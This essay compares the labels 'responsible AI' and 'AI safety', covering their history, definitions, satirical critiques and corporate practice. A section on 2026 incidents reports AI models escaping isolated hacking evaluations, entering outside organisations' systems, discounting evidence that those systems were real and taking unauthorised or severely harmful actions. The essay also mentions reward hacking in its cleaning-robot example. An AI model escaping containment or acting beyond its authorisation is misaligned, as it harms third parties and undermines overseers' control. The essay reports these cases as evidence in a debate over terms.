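# "Responsible AI" and "AI safety": the dispute over the two labels and what each covers

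## Where "responsible AI" and "AI safety" came from

"Responsible AI" and "AI safety" are two names for the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm. Companies, governments and universities use both, often for the same tasks, such as testing a product before release, checking a model for bias and guarding personal data. "AI safety" caught on around 2015 among researchers who feared that a sufficiently powerful AI might wipe out humanity, while "responsible AI" spread from 2017 through technology companies and consulting firms. Both terms have since broadened, and people now disagree about what each one includes and whether either contains the other.

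### The labels and their neighbours

AI ethics is the study of the moral questions that AI raises, above all bias, justice and accountability. *Gender Shades*, a landmark paper in the field that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented in 2018, showed that facial-recognition systems performed worse on women and on people with darker skin, especially darker-skinned women. In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a history of the subject for the UK research programme BRAID, Tollon and Vallor (2025) call the paper ground-breaking and credit Buolamwini's films and poetry with carrying its message beyond researchers.

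Responsible AI is a label for principles and practices meant to make AI socially acceptable to build and use. *What is Responsible AI?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and societal impact. Microsoft's responsible AI principles are typical: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Companies with such principles use them in internal ethics reviews, risk assessments and product tests. Microsoft's list treats safety as one part of responsible AI, which is a difficulty for the view that responsible AI is a part of safety.

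European policy favours the label "trustworthy AI" for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. An expert group reporting to the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019.

AI safety is a label for work to prevent harm from AI, though people disagree about whether it covers all harms or mainly catastrophic ones. A typical AI safety question is how to stop a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess from covering up a mess instead of removing it.

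AI security usually means protecting AI systems against deliberate attack. For example, researchers try to make an image classifier misread a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and then look for defences. Some governments also use the term to mean protecting the public from people who misuse AI.

Four more established terms appear alongside these. Data governance means the rules and controls for how an organisation collects, documents, stores, uses and deletes data. Privacy is people's protection against others gathering, inferring or disclosing information about them without good reason. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its specified function under stated conditions. Compliance means meeting the laws, regulations and standards that apply to an organisation, and being able to prove it.

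### "Responsible AI": from research policy to company principles

The word "responsible" was used in science policy before it was applied to AI. Between 2011 and 2015, a movement called Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) formed, mostly in Europe, around writers such as René von Schomberg and Jack Stilgoe. According to Tollon and Vallor, RRI grew out of technology assessment, a branch of the social study of science that had shifted from forecasting new technologies to opening up decisions about them. Von Schomberg wanted governments to judge an innovation by more than its expected market benefits and risks. Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten wrote in 2013 of "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". None of them was thinking particularly of AI, and synthetic biology was a more common example.

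RRI also changed what the word "responsible" applied to. In ordinary speech, the person responsible is the one who answers for an outcome. Von Schomberg tied responsibility for modern innovations mainly to the properties of the product, and less to its owners and creators, so a "responsible" technology came to mean something like a socially benign one. Tollon and Vallor find a tension in this, because it is unclear whether the product itself is responsible or only its use in a particular setting. A face-matching program that is equally accurate for everyone may be harmless on a phone's lock screen and sinister at a protest march. Responsible AI has the same difficulty, since a system can be fair, transparent and accountable and still serve an indefensible purpose.

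By their account, the label "responsible AI" emerged in 2017 as a "reassuring-sounding banner" for programmes at AI companies and large consulting firms. These programmes were meant to bring AI products into line with society's expectations of fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy. Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, PwC and Accenture have all since produced responsible AI documents, each with its own principles or core values. They had reason to do so because AI in recruiting, criminal sentencing, facial recognition and voter profiling had caused a run of public scandals, and by 2019 various bodies had issued more than 80 sets of guidelines.

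The companies could have called this work "ethics", a term that was spreading in academic research. The number of academic articles with both "AI" and "ethics" in their titles rose from 10 in 2015 to 342 in 2020. Tollon and Vallor suspect that "responsible" appealed to companies because it let them promise good conduct without inviting the open-ended questions that "ethics" raises.

It is hard to tell how much any of this owed to RRI. Tollon and Vallor connect the two vocabularies by meaning, since both use "responsible" for technology with desirable characteristics, but a shared meaning doesn't show that one came from the other. Companies could easily have chosen such a flattering word without drawing on European policy literature.

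Companies seem to have taken up the practice soon after the label appeared. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work in companies. The search started at 2018 because most technology companies began to engage actively with responsible AI that year. It found two studies from 2019, the earliest, and 49 from 2024. The search terms give an idea of how much the label covers, as they included "fairness", "harm", "ethics" and "biases", but also "safety" and "red teaming" (attacking one's own system to find its faults).

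### "AI safety": from extinction to accidents

The community that made "AI safety" a familiar phrase existed before the phrase did. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues) dates the community to the early 2000s and describes people who shared an interest in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Many of them also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the community's ideas back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of machines that match or exceed human intelligence.

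There is a small dispute over who first used the name "AI safety". Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016; the second name is evidently a joke) report in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that Roman Yampolskiy coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" and its short form "AI Safety" in 2010, and presented the idea at a peer-reviewed conference in 2011. Before that, they write, people mostly spoke of "machine ethics" or "friendly AI". They allow that someone may have used the phrase informally earlier, and they found "safe AI" in a 1995 engineering journal. Yampolskiy has a personal stake in this account.

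The main source on the adoption of the phrase "AI safety", as distinct from its coining, is David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who counts himself a long-time member of the community that adopted it and was a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he dates the adoption to "around 2015". He thinks people worried about extinction took up the phrase to try to make their concern respectable, by broadening it to include such things as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

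The events of 2015 fit his date. In January the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, brought about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *2015 a year in review*, few AI researchers had been thinking about AI safety beforehand, and by the end essentially everyone present had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". This is the organiser's own account and may be flattering, but funding did follow. That summer the institute announced $7 million for 37 "AI safety research teams", funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

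Krueger's example of the broadening is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make some other mistake in implementation. It sorts accidents by where things go wrong. A designer may specify a bad objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check the system against it often. Or the objective may be fine, but the system still does damage because it is learning by trial and error or because its training data did not prepare it for the setting where it now works.

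An imaginary office-cleaning robot carries the five research problems of the title:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for an office free of messes by switching off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people what they have lost.
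- Safe exploration: the robot tries out mopping techniques and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift, meaning a change between training conditions and working conditions: cleaning methods from an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

The vase example shows that Amodei and colleagues saw AI safety as an ordinary engineering problem, one that can arise without a machine cleverer than its makers. If the robot's reward covers only cleaning, it will ignore everything else in the room and break a vase to work slightly faster. Designers can't add a penalty for each breakable object, because nobody can list them all. Penalising the distance between the room's present state and its starting state, *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), would reward the robot for resisting every change, including the ones people make. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the room with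 how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that simply stops while carrying a heavy box could cause harm.

Much public discussion of AI accidents had focused on superintelligent systems with the wrong goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that accidents could be discussed without such extreme scenarios, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Olah (2016) made the same point more bluntly in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper, and asked for grounding in "real machine learning research".

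The paper is ambiguous about whether AI safety includes topics such as privacy and fairness. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues describe accidents as "another class of problem", separate from privacy, security and fairness. Near the end, they list privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". The paper can therefore be cited both for and against including data protection in AI safety.

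The paper supports Krueger's account of its effect, because it gave "AI safety" a meaning that let machine-learning researchers work on it without holding any view about extinction. The evidence for his account of the motive is thinner. Amodei and colleagues gave precision as their reason, and Krueger presents his reading as a personal one. Both motives are possible, since Amodei and colleagues also expected their approach to help against risks "both short- and long-term".

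The meaning of "AI safety" broadened so much that some of the people behind the change wanted a narrower term again. Krueger recalls that "existential safety" caught on as a way to counter the dilution, and that others began to say "alignment" for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals that conflict with those of its creators or the interests of humanity. In his 2021 PhD thesis he wrote that "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the popular term. He says "AI safety" is now shorthand for existential safety again, but also covers a larger set of concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that writers often define the field by catastrophic harm from future systems, whereas *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points to the International AI Safety Report of 2025, whose subjects include cyberattacks and disinformation by malicious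 people.

### Field, property and remit

Part of the confusion comes from ambiguity rather than history, because each label can name a research field, a property of a system, or the matters an institution is responsible for.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the difference between the two fields as mostly one of emphasis, with AI safety researchers concentrating on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and AI ethicists on matters like bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use. Häggström mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought the two terms were near-synonyms until he went to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022 and learned that the two communities "despise each other". To compare the two literatures, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used the 1,770 papers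 of two conferences for AI ethics. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and other organisations, plus some individual researchers. Their AI safety sample is therefore defined largely by who published the papers.

Safety, as a property of a system, does not depend on who studied the system. Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, define safety as the reduction or eradication of harm, and give the example of regulators certifying an aircraft as airworthy against technical standards. They add that people's experience of safety can differ from such standards, as when airports brought in full-body scanners and passengers objected to the intrusion on their privacy. People can therefore disagree about safety as a property too, but that disagreement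 is about harm, not about which researchers belong to which community.

A government can change what an AI institute covers even when AI systems have not changed. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Tollon and Vallor report, removed unfair bias and the protection of free speech from its mission.

Whether a program that marks down job applications from women is an AI safety matter depends on whether "AI safety" means a field, a property of systems, or an institute's remit. AI ethicists, rather than researchers in the safety field, have done most of the work on such cases. The program lacks the property of safety if unfairly losing out on a job counts as the kind of harm that makes a system unsafe. It falls within an institute's remit only if the government has told that institute to deal with such cases. A person can consistently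 call the program unsafe while holding that it belongs to neither the field nor a given institute's remit. Disputes go wrong when someone cites an institute's mission statement to prove what safety is, or cites safety researchers' interests to settle what an institute ought to test.

"Responsible AI" has the same ambiguity. Tollon and Vallor separate four meanings of the term: an interdisciplinary research agenda, a governance ambition, a desired type of product and a broad community. The agenda and the community make up a field, the type of product is a property, and the governance ambition is close to a remit, though often one that a company sets for itself.

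People dispute the labels because they affect who counts as an expert and who gets funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe communities policing who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and which venues confer status. The teams in the 2015 grant round had to be AI safety teams, and BRAID (£15.9 million over six years) began as a response to a funding call titled "Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem". AI ethicists often complain that AI safety drains attention and resources from their own work. Häggström, whose sympathies are on the safety side, cites two early studies that suggest otherwise, though he considers neither conclusive. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after warnings about extinction had made headlines. The other was an experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems.

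Labels also determine what a law or official order covers. Coleman and colleagues note that the US executive order of October 2023 adopted "AI safety" as the guiding term for standards against harms ranging from intellectual property violations to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

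## The objection that "responsible AI" is vague and too narrow

Critics call "responsible AI" both vague and too narrow. Both can be true, because the term has no agreed meaning and each organisation is free to supply its own. Tollon and Vallor think that some companies supply an "artificially narrow and restrictive definition", one that reassures the public that experts have solved the problems of AI or soon will. A company can arrive at a narrow definition without ethics-washing (using ethical language as cover for unchanged practice), by listing only the checks it already knows how to run.

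### How unsettled the meaning is

The most direct evidence of vagueness comes from *Unravelling Responsible AI* (2025), a review of reviews by Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues that examined how academic authors define the term. They searched four databases for systematic reviews (papers that gather the research on a question by a stated method) published between 2013 and May 2024. They found 555 papers after removing duplicates and kept 12, excluding some because their methods were not described well enough to repeat. Five of the 12 gave no definition or explanation of responsible AI, although all 12 were written as if readers would know what it was.

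Five of the 12 reviews are weak evidence against a whole literature, and the sample is odd. The search required only some form of the word "responsible", together with "AI" and a word such as "review", so it returned reviews of AI in dentistry, of playful ways to teach children about AI and of the risks of ChatGPT. Someone who writes about dentistry and mentions responsibility in passing has little reason to define responsible AI, and two of the 12 reviews do not explicitly use the term. The count better supports the milder claim that many authors treat the phrase as ordinary English.

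Among the authors who did explain what they meant, Reyes-Cruz and colleagues found five uses of "responsible" and "responsibility". Some meant accountability, or who answers for an automated decision that goes wrong. Others meant an organisation's duty to society, a set of principles for building AI, the conduct of the people who use it, or the personal and professional motives for following the principles. If a hospital called its diagnostic program "responsible AI", patients could not tell whether it meant that a named doctor answers for each diagnosis, that the hospital reports on its social impact, that the supplier followed a fairness guideline, that the nurses took a course, or that the staff are sincerely committed.

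Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, tried to extract a definition of responsible AI from the literature. In December 2021 they searched four databases for papers from 2020 and 2021, found 10,313 and kept 254. Only five of the 254 set out what responsible AI consists of. Their lists range from four items to twelve, and the longest includes dignity, solidarity and social good. All five include fairness, accountability and transparency, four include privacy, and two include safety.

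The figure of five papers in 254, which Reyes-Cruz and colleagues cite in support of their own result, is weaker evidence than it seems. The search was for papers on AI that mentioned privacy along with ethics, trust or explanation, and the search string did not include the word "responsible". Many of the 254 papers were therefore about other topics, such as how to explain a program's decisions or how to train it without exposing personal data, and did not need the term.

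Göllner and colleagues also compared the terms used to define four labels: responsible, ethical, trustworthy and human-centred AI. Explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, ethics, security, privacy and transparency appeared under all four. These eight terms made up 24% of the total, which implies about 33 terms in all. The 24% figure is weak evidence that the four labels mean quite different things, because the overlap can't be larger than the shortest of the four lists, and the list for human-centred AI came from a single source. Many of the terms that appeared under only one label were from the trustworthy AI list, which drew on eight sources. The figure also measures only shared vocabulary, and two authors may both write "fairness" and mean different things by it.

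As a remedy, Göllner and colleagues proposed a unified definition, under which responsible AI is human-centred, earns users' trust by deciding ethically, explains its decisions and protects privacy through a secure implementation. Safety was one of the eight terms common to all four labels, but they left it out when they sorted those terms under the headings of ethics, security, privacy and explainability. Their definition therefore does not name safety, which Microsoft lists among its responsible AI principles.

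A loose term still has some merit. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues allow that some principles may be broad on purpose, because ethical questions about AI often have no single right answer. They ask authors to say what they mean by the term rather than agree on one definition. They also suggest replacing "responsible AI" with a phrase such as "AI made responsibly", so that the public is less likely to think the program itself bears responsibility. They worry more about attempts to make the term exact. According to several of the reviews they read, there are too many frameworks for responsible AI and few are practical enough to use. Nobody has said what would count as practical, however, and a company that wants something definite can simply make a checklist.

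### Passing every test for a bad purpose

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), the best-known satire in the field, targets fairness, accountability and transparency, the items common to all five of those definitions. It takes the form of a straight-faced conference paper about work for an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that wants to relieve food shortages and population ageing by rendering old people into a nutritious slurry. The company has run out of volunteers, so its algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties who look over 60 in photographs, and sends drones to fetch them. Focus groups dislike the idea, so the company asks the researchers for help. They set about making the algorithm fair (free of biases that lead to discrimination), accountable (answerable to the people subject to it) and transparent (open about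 how and why it reaches its decisions).

For fairness, they run the system on 900 photographs of employees and relatives, who have consented by way of their employment contracts. White cisgender men, that is, white men who are not transgender, turn out to be much the likeliest to be marked for mulching. The company's engineers respond by adding data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour. A second audit gives what the researchers call "far fairer results". A few of the 30 groups show what happened:

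| Group | Marked for mulching, first audit | Marked for mulching, second audit |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White cisgender women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| Latino transgender men | 3.3% | 47.3% |
| Native American transgender women | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Average of all 30 groups, each counted equally | 9.0% | 49.6% |

The rate for white cisgender men did not move. The gap closed because the rate for all 29 other groups went up, and on the equal-weighted average the improved system condemns more than five times as many people. The fairness test cannot register this. In effect it asks whether P(marked | *g*), the probability that the system marks a member of group *g*, is the same for every *g*. A system that marks nobody passes perfectly, and so does a system that marks everybody, because the condition limits the differences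 between the rates and puts no limit on their level. (The researchers announce that they will check whether the system's errors fall evenly. To count errors, though, one would have to know who truly deserves mulching, and the tables give only how often the system marks each group.)

For accountability, the drone tells the old person about the decision and allows ten seconds for an objection, which goes to a human operator who can confirm or reverse it. After the mulching, the company also sends the relatives the serial numbers of the food products concerned and gives them 30 days to appeal. If it made a mistake, it will supply another elderly person "of equal or greater wholesomeness and social utility" at a discount. For transparency, the drone provides a list of the variables behind the decision, such as the number of Facebook friends and birthday cards, with the person's score on each.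 Some of the company's measures would be good practice anywhere, such as giving up its right to sue outside researchers who audit the software and opening a website where anyone can try the model.

To show that a set of principles is insufficient, the satire needs only one case that satisfies all of them and is plainly wrong, and mulching is meant to be that case. A defender of the principles may deny that it satisfies them. Ten seconds with a call-centre operator does not make a company answerable to the people it is about to kill, and people who could really hold Logan-Nolan to account would close it down. This reply seems right, but it makes accountability harder to audit. An auditor can check whether there is an appeal form, but cannot check accountability in the stronger sense without first settling what the company owes to the people it affects, and there is no agreed test for that.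 The defender must therefore choose between a weak reading of "accountable", which Logan-Nolan can pass, and a strong one, which would stop Logan-Nolan but which nobody knows how to certify, and to that extent the term's vagueness and its narrowness are the same problem.

Another reply is that most lists of principles have more than three items. The definition from Göllner and colleagues includes good intentions and consistency with a society's laws, which would exclude mulching because it is murder. The satire is most effective against the three-principle version. The objection is harder to answer when the purpose is lawful but disputed, as with the face-matching program at a protest march.

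Keyes and colleagues attribute their own criticism to imagined objectors, who might complain that the researchers treat ethics as a set of boxes to tick, ignore how the system exploits existing inequality, and give the company scientific legitimacy by working with it. The fairness audit supports these complaints. Its table compares people by race and gender but has no row for lonely people, because the system is meant to select them. No step of the procedure addresses who gave Logan-Nolan the power to decide.

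Real frameworks have some of the same gaps. According to the literature that Reyes-Cruz and colleagues surveyed, private companies provide most frameworks, and much of the effort goes into the algorithm during development, for example to build in fairness. An employer can find a toolkit for checking whether a hiring program favours men, but there is no toolkit for an applicant who thinks no program should rank her at all. Comparing groups is still worth doing. Buolamwini and Gebru used it to expose failures in facial recognition systems that companies had been selling.

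"AI safety" is open to similar criticism. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, including Keyes and Hutson, 2026) brings the mulching company back to satirize pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make language models reflect the differing values of many communities. The new firm, ValueMulch, surveys 32 communities and scores its model by the gap between the rate at which the model mulches a group and the rate the community would prefer. If a community wants its dissidents mulched, the model gets a perfect score for mulching them at the preferred rate, and the results table reports an error of 0.00 for dissidents in one community. The 2019 audit at least required equal treatment, whereas ValueMulch's score allows any inequality the community prefers.

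ValueMulch also certifies its models as safe, using a benchmark of 4,000 scenarios. The benchmark checks, among other things, whether the model cites the correct section of the community's written principles while mulching. People may opt out if they pay a monthly fee or reach a minimum score for social utility. In a note written out of character, Hong and colleagues say that they do not think all alignment work is evil. They object to treating the choice of values as a technical problem when doing so allows the harm to go ahead. That objection applies to any label that its users have turned into a score, not only to "responsible AI".

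### Sign-off and testing

Inside companies, the objection that responsible AI is too narrow is more practical. In TechTarget's *The AI market does not understand AI safety*, Stuart Battersby complains that vendors conflate responsible AI with AI safety, so their customers believe a system is safe when nobody has shown that it is. He says responsible AI often refers to governance, meaning policies, principles and a workflow for deciding who must approve a project. He uses AI safety to mean testing what the system does, including whether it produces harmful content, has adequate controls or is biased. His company's chief executive adds that projects in heavily regulated industries get through governance and then run into trouble for lack of safety testing.

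Battersby is chief technology officer of Chatterbox Labs, which sells safety testing, so he has a commercial reason to find such testing missing. He reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, failed all of his company's safety checks, and that models from Google and OpenAI failed some. Those results concern old models and a test that his own firm designed. But his distinction does not depend on them, because it separates approving a system from testing it, whatever the test covers. This is not the usual distinction, since he counts bias as a safety matter, while most people would call it the central topic of responsible AI.

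This is too harsh as a description of responsible AI everywhere. At Microsoft, people with "responsible AI" in their job titles do work on outputs. Computer Weekly's *Why responsible AI is a business imperative* quotes Mehrnoosh Sameki, who leads responsible AI tools for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Sameki describes a product that filters violent and hateful content, detects jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions) and can rewrite an answer that has no basis in the source material. The article also advises companies to have a red team attack the model before approval. Such work may be less common elsewhere. The article cites a finding by Accenture, the consulting firm, that only a tiny percentage of organisations have both assessed their risks and put best practices in place at scale, which is closer to what Battersby describes.

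Sign-off also catches things that testing misses. Frank Buytendijk, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, gives Computer Weekly the example of an insurance company that uses AI to search customers' social media pictures for people who smoke but said on their applications that they don't. An output test will find nothing wrong if the program recognises cigarettes reliably and equally well for everyone. But the company is using the data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, which European data protection law restricts. The person most likely to notice is a reviewer whose form asks where the data came from. This kind of review can raise the question of purpose, which the mulching researchers never asked. Whether it does depends on the questions in the form and the reviewer's authority to refuse, and a workflow that exists mainly to move projects along will provide neither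 the right questions nor that authority.

Diya Wynn, who leads responsible AI at Amazon Web Services, considers the term broad. She told Computer Weekly that she prefers it to "AI ethics" because it takes the conversation beyond moral connotations to security, privacy and compliance, all of which an organisation needs to deal with risks and unintended effects. This is a fair point about the range of topics. Few people would ask an ethics committee how to encrypt a database, but a company that leaks its customers' medical records has harmed them even if it has thought carefully about bias.

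But adding topics would not have helped Logan-Nolan's victims, because the company could have encrypted its list of old and unloved people and complied with every rule on data storage. The critics want to ask whether a system should exist and who gets to decide. Wynn's reason for preferring "responsible" may even make those questions less likely to come up, since she is glad to get beyond moral connotations. She is one executive, though, so her preference is only slight evidence about the industry.

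### Andrew Ng's case for the term

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, thinks "responsible AI" is a better label than "AI safety". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, a letter from the week of an international AI summit in Paris, Ng (2025) argues that a general-purpose technology is neither safe nor unsafe, and that whether it causes harm depends on how people use it. He compares "AI safety" to "laptop safety", an idea he finds obviously flawed because people can use laptops well or badly. He wants to stamp out harmful applications such as sexual deepfakes of real people and unsafe medical diagnoses, and he likes the word "responsible" because it reminds people that avoiding such applications is up to them. His motive is also political, since he thinks the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in Britain wasted time on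 "science-fiction AI fears" and slowed European development.

Ng concedes that an aeroplane can be unsafe by construction, meaning that it has a large chance of mishap "even in the hands of an attentive and skilled pilot". We can apply the same test to AI by assuming a careful operator and asking whether the harm remains. Deepfake pornography is a matter of use, because the harm comes from someone who wants to cause it. But a careful doctor may use a diagnostic program exactly as intended and still get a wrong diagnosis, and then the fault lies in the program. At least one of the harms Ng lists can therefore come from how a system is built.

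His point about language is weaker. He holds that "AI safety" presupposes that the underlying technology can be unsafe. But he also says he wants safe food, and the phrase "food safety" presupposes only that some food is dangerous, not that food as such is. Even laptops don't fully fit the comparison, since a laptop whose battery catches fire is unsafe whatever its owner is doing with it.

Ng's advice to keep the people in view still stands, but his preferred term, "responsible AI", doesn't quite do that. Towards the end of the letter he writes "responsible [use of] AI", adding the bracketed words himself. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues wanted to change the same phrase to "AI made responsibly". Ng's version places the responsibility with users, while theirs places it with makers, and "responsible AI" alone doesn't settle which is meant.

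### The 2026 test incidents

The argument faced a harder test in the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that models had entered outsiders' real computer systems during evaluations. Companies measure a model's hacking ability by giving it mock targets to break into, and they normally keep the exercise off the internet. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of such an isolated test environment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its records and found cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

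Ng would presumably read these cases as careless use of a technology by people who should have checked the connection. Anthropic's first reading was roughly the same. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, the company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. Two facts support this reading. The test was designed to have the models attack something, and the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

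By September Anthropic had revised its view. After a closer study that included a fourth incident, it still held that the incidents would not have happened if the test had been properly sealed off. But it also found that the models had tended to discount evidence that the outside systems were real, and had been willing to continue the task even when doing so could cause harm. The company regretted having relied in July on what the models had written about their own beliefs. When its researchers reran parts of one incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

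The most useful evidence for judging Ng's view comes from Anthropic, which built a simulated version of the situation and put several models through it. The model from the most worrying incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Since the situation was the same for all of them, the difference must come from the models. There are reasons for caution, because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, Anthropic is unsure how far the result carries over to the real world, and the company was studying its own products. Still, the September verdict reflects worse on those products than the July one did, and Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator.

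Two other cases that summer are even harder to blame on a mistake in the set-up. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that really was isolated. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions. People chose the conditions in both tests, so one may still hold them responsible.

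The intrusions at Anthropic had two causes, an open connection and a model that would exploit it, and removing either would have prevented them. More than 200 AI and cybersecurity researchers took the same view in an open letter in October, reported in NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. They asked for more AI safety research and better containment, including physically separating such tests from the internet.

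Ng could reply that his test for aeroplanes assumes an attentive pilot and that Anthropic's testers were not attentive, so their incidents don't strictly count as faults of construction. This seems to show that the test is too strict. If the same pilot error sends two types of aircraft into the same storm, and one type usually crashes while the other usually gets through, engineers will say that the second type is safer. Ng could more plausibly say that the incidents do not make AI in general unsafe, since Anthropic thinks such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. But some models would still be less safe than others at a given kind of work, which is what people mean when they call an aeroplane unsafe. If a company followed his advice and spoke only of responsible use, that term would cover the misconfigured test but not the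 difference between 80% and 30%.

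## The objection that "responsible AI" carries a bad history

Some critics object to the term "responsible AI" because of its history, so a clearer or broader definition wouldn't answer them. They say companies chose a flattering word, used it to keep regulators away, and later got rid of many of the people whose job was to act on it. In the United States the term has also become partisan. None of this proves that the work behind the label is bad, but it gives customers and regulators a reason to ask what companies are promising when they use it.

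### Why companies said "responsible"

Tollon and Vallor suspect that companies chose "responsible" to avoid the open-ended questions of "ethics". They point out that calling work responsible already expresses approval of it, so a company can benefit from that approval without saying what it is for. "Responsible" may also sound cheaper. Ethics seems to need people trained in moral and political argument, whereas a company can take responsibility to mean following the right process with tools such as checklists, impact assessments and fairness benchmarks, and leave all of that to its engineers.

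This is a plausible guess about motive, and Tollon and Vallor offer it as "one possible reason". They quote no company documents or interviews showing what executives had in mind. Most of the practitioners interviewed for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice* said that their companies had mostly reacted to outside pressure, such as threats to their reputation or the risk of breaking rules. A company that worries about its reputation will presumably like a word that sounds good, but the interviews concern why companies acted rather than why they preferred one word to another.

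The titles that companies gave their principles are a better test. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (De Laat, 2021) lists them for 19 companies. Seven used "ethics" or "ethical", among them Sony, Samsung and Salesforce, and six used "responsible", among them Microsoft, Accenture and McKinsey. The software firm Sage used both words and is counted in both groups. Seven companies used neither, including Google, which called its list "AI principles". So companies in general did not avoid the word "ethics". Even Microsoft, which used "responsible" for its principles, put "Ethics" in the name of the internal committee that advises on them.

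De Laat's list gives some support to Tollon and Vallor. He sorted each company's principles into five common ones (fairness, transparency, security or safety, privacy, and accountability) and broader commitments, such as respect for human rights or benefit to society. All seven companies with "ethics" in the title made at least one broader commitment. Only three of the 19 made none: Microsoft and McKinsey, whose titles included "responsible", and Intel, whose principles had no title. This is what one would expect if "responsible" made it easier to stop at the items an engineer can work on. But the other four "responsible" companies did make broader commitments, and the numbers are so small that one company rewriting its web page could change the result.

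### Ethics-washing and self-regulation

Critics coined "ethics-washing" by analogy with "greenwashing", a superficial show of concern for the environment. They suspect that companies hope their principles will convince governments that laws are unnecessary.

De Laat checked whether 24 companies had acted on their principles. All of them built their own AI and had either published principles or joined the Partnership on AI, a coalition that large technology companies founded in 2016 and whose members commit to its tenets. He searched the web, up to early 2021, for anything the companies reported doing. Fourteen had not changed how they governed AI. Two had only made their teams more diverse. Five, all large, had set up an internal ethics committee, and three (SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind) had also brought in a panel of outside advisers. Half of the 24 had produced no training materials or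 software tools.

Tollon and Vallor report this as only half the companies having taken any concrete steps, which is a little harsh. The two groups of inactive companies overlap only partly, and 15 of the 24 had done something under one heading or the other. If we sort the companies by the titles of their principles, the result is awkward for critics of the word "responsible":

| Title of the company's AI principles | Companies | Reported at least one step | Reported none |
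|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "responsible" | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Contains "ethics" or "ethical" | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither word, or no title | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| No principles of its own, only membership of the Partnership | 5 | 2 | 3 |

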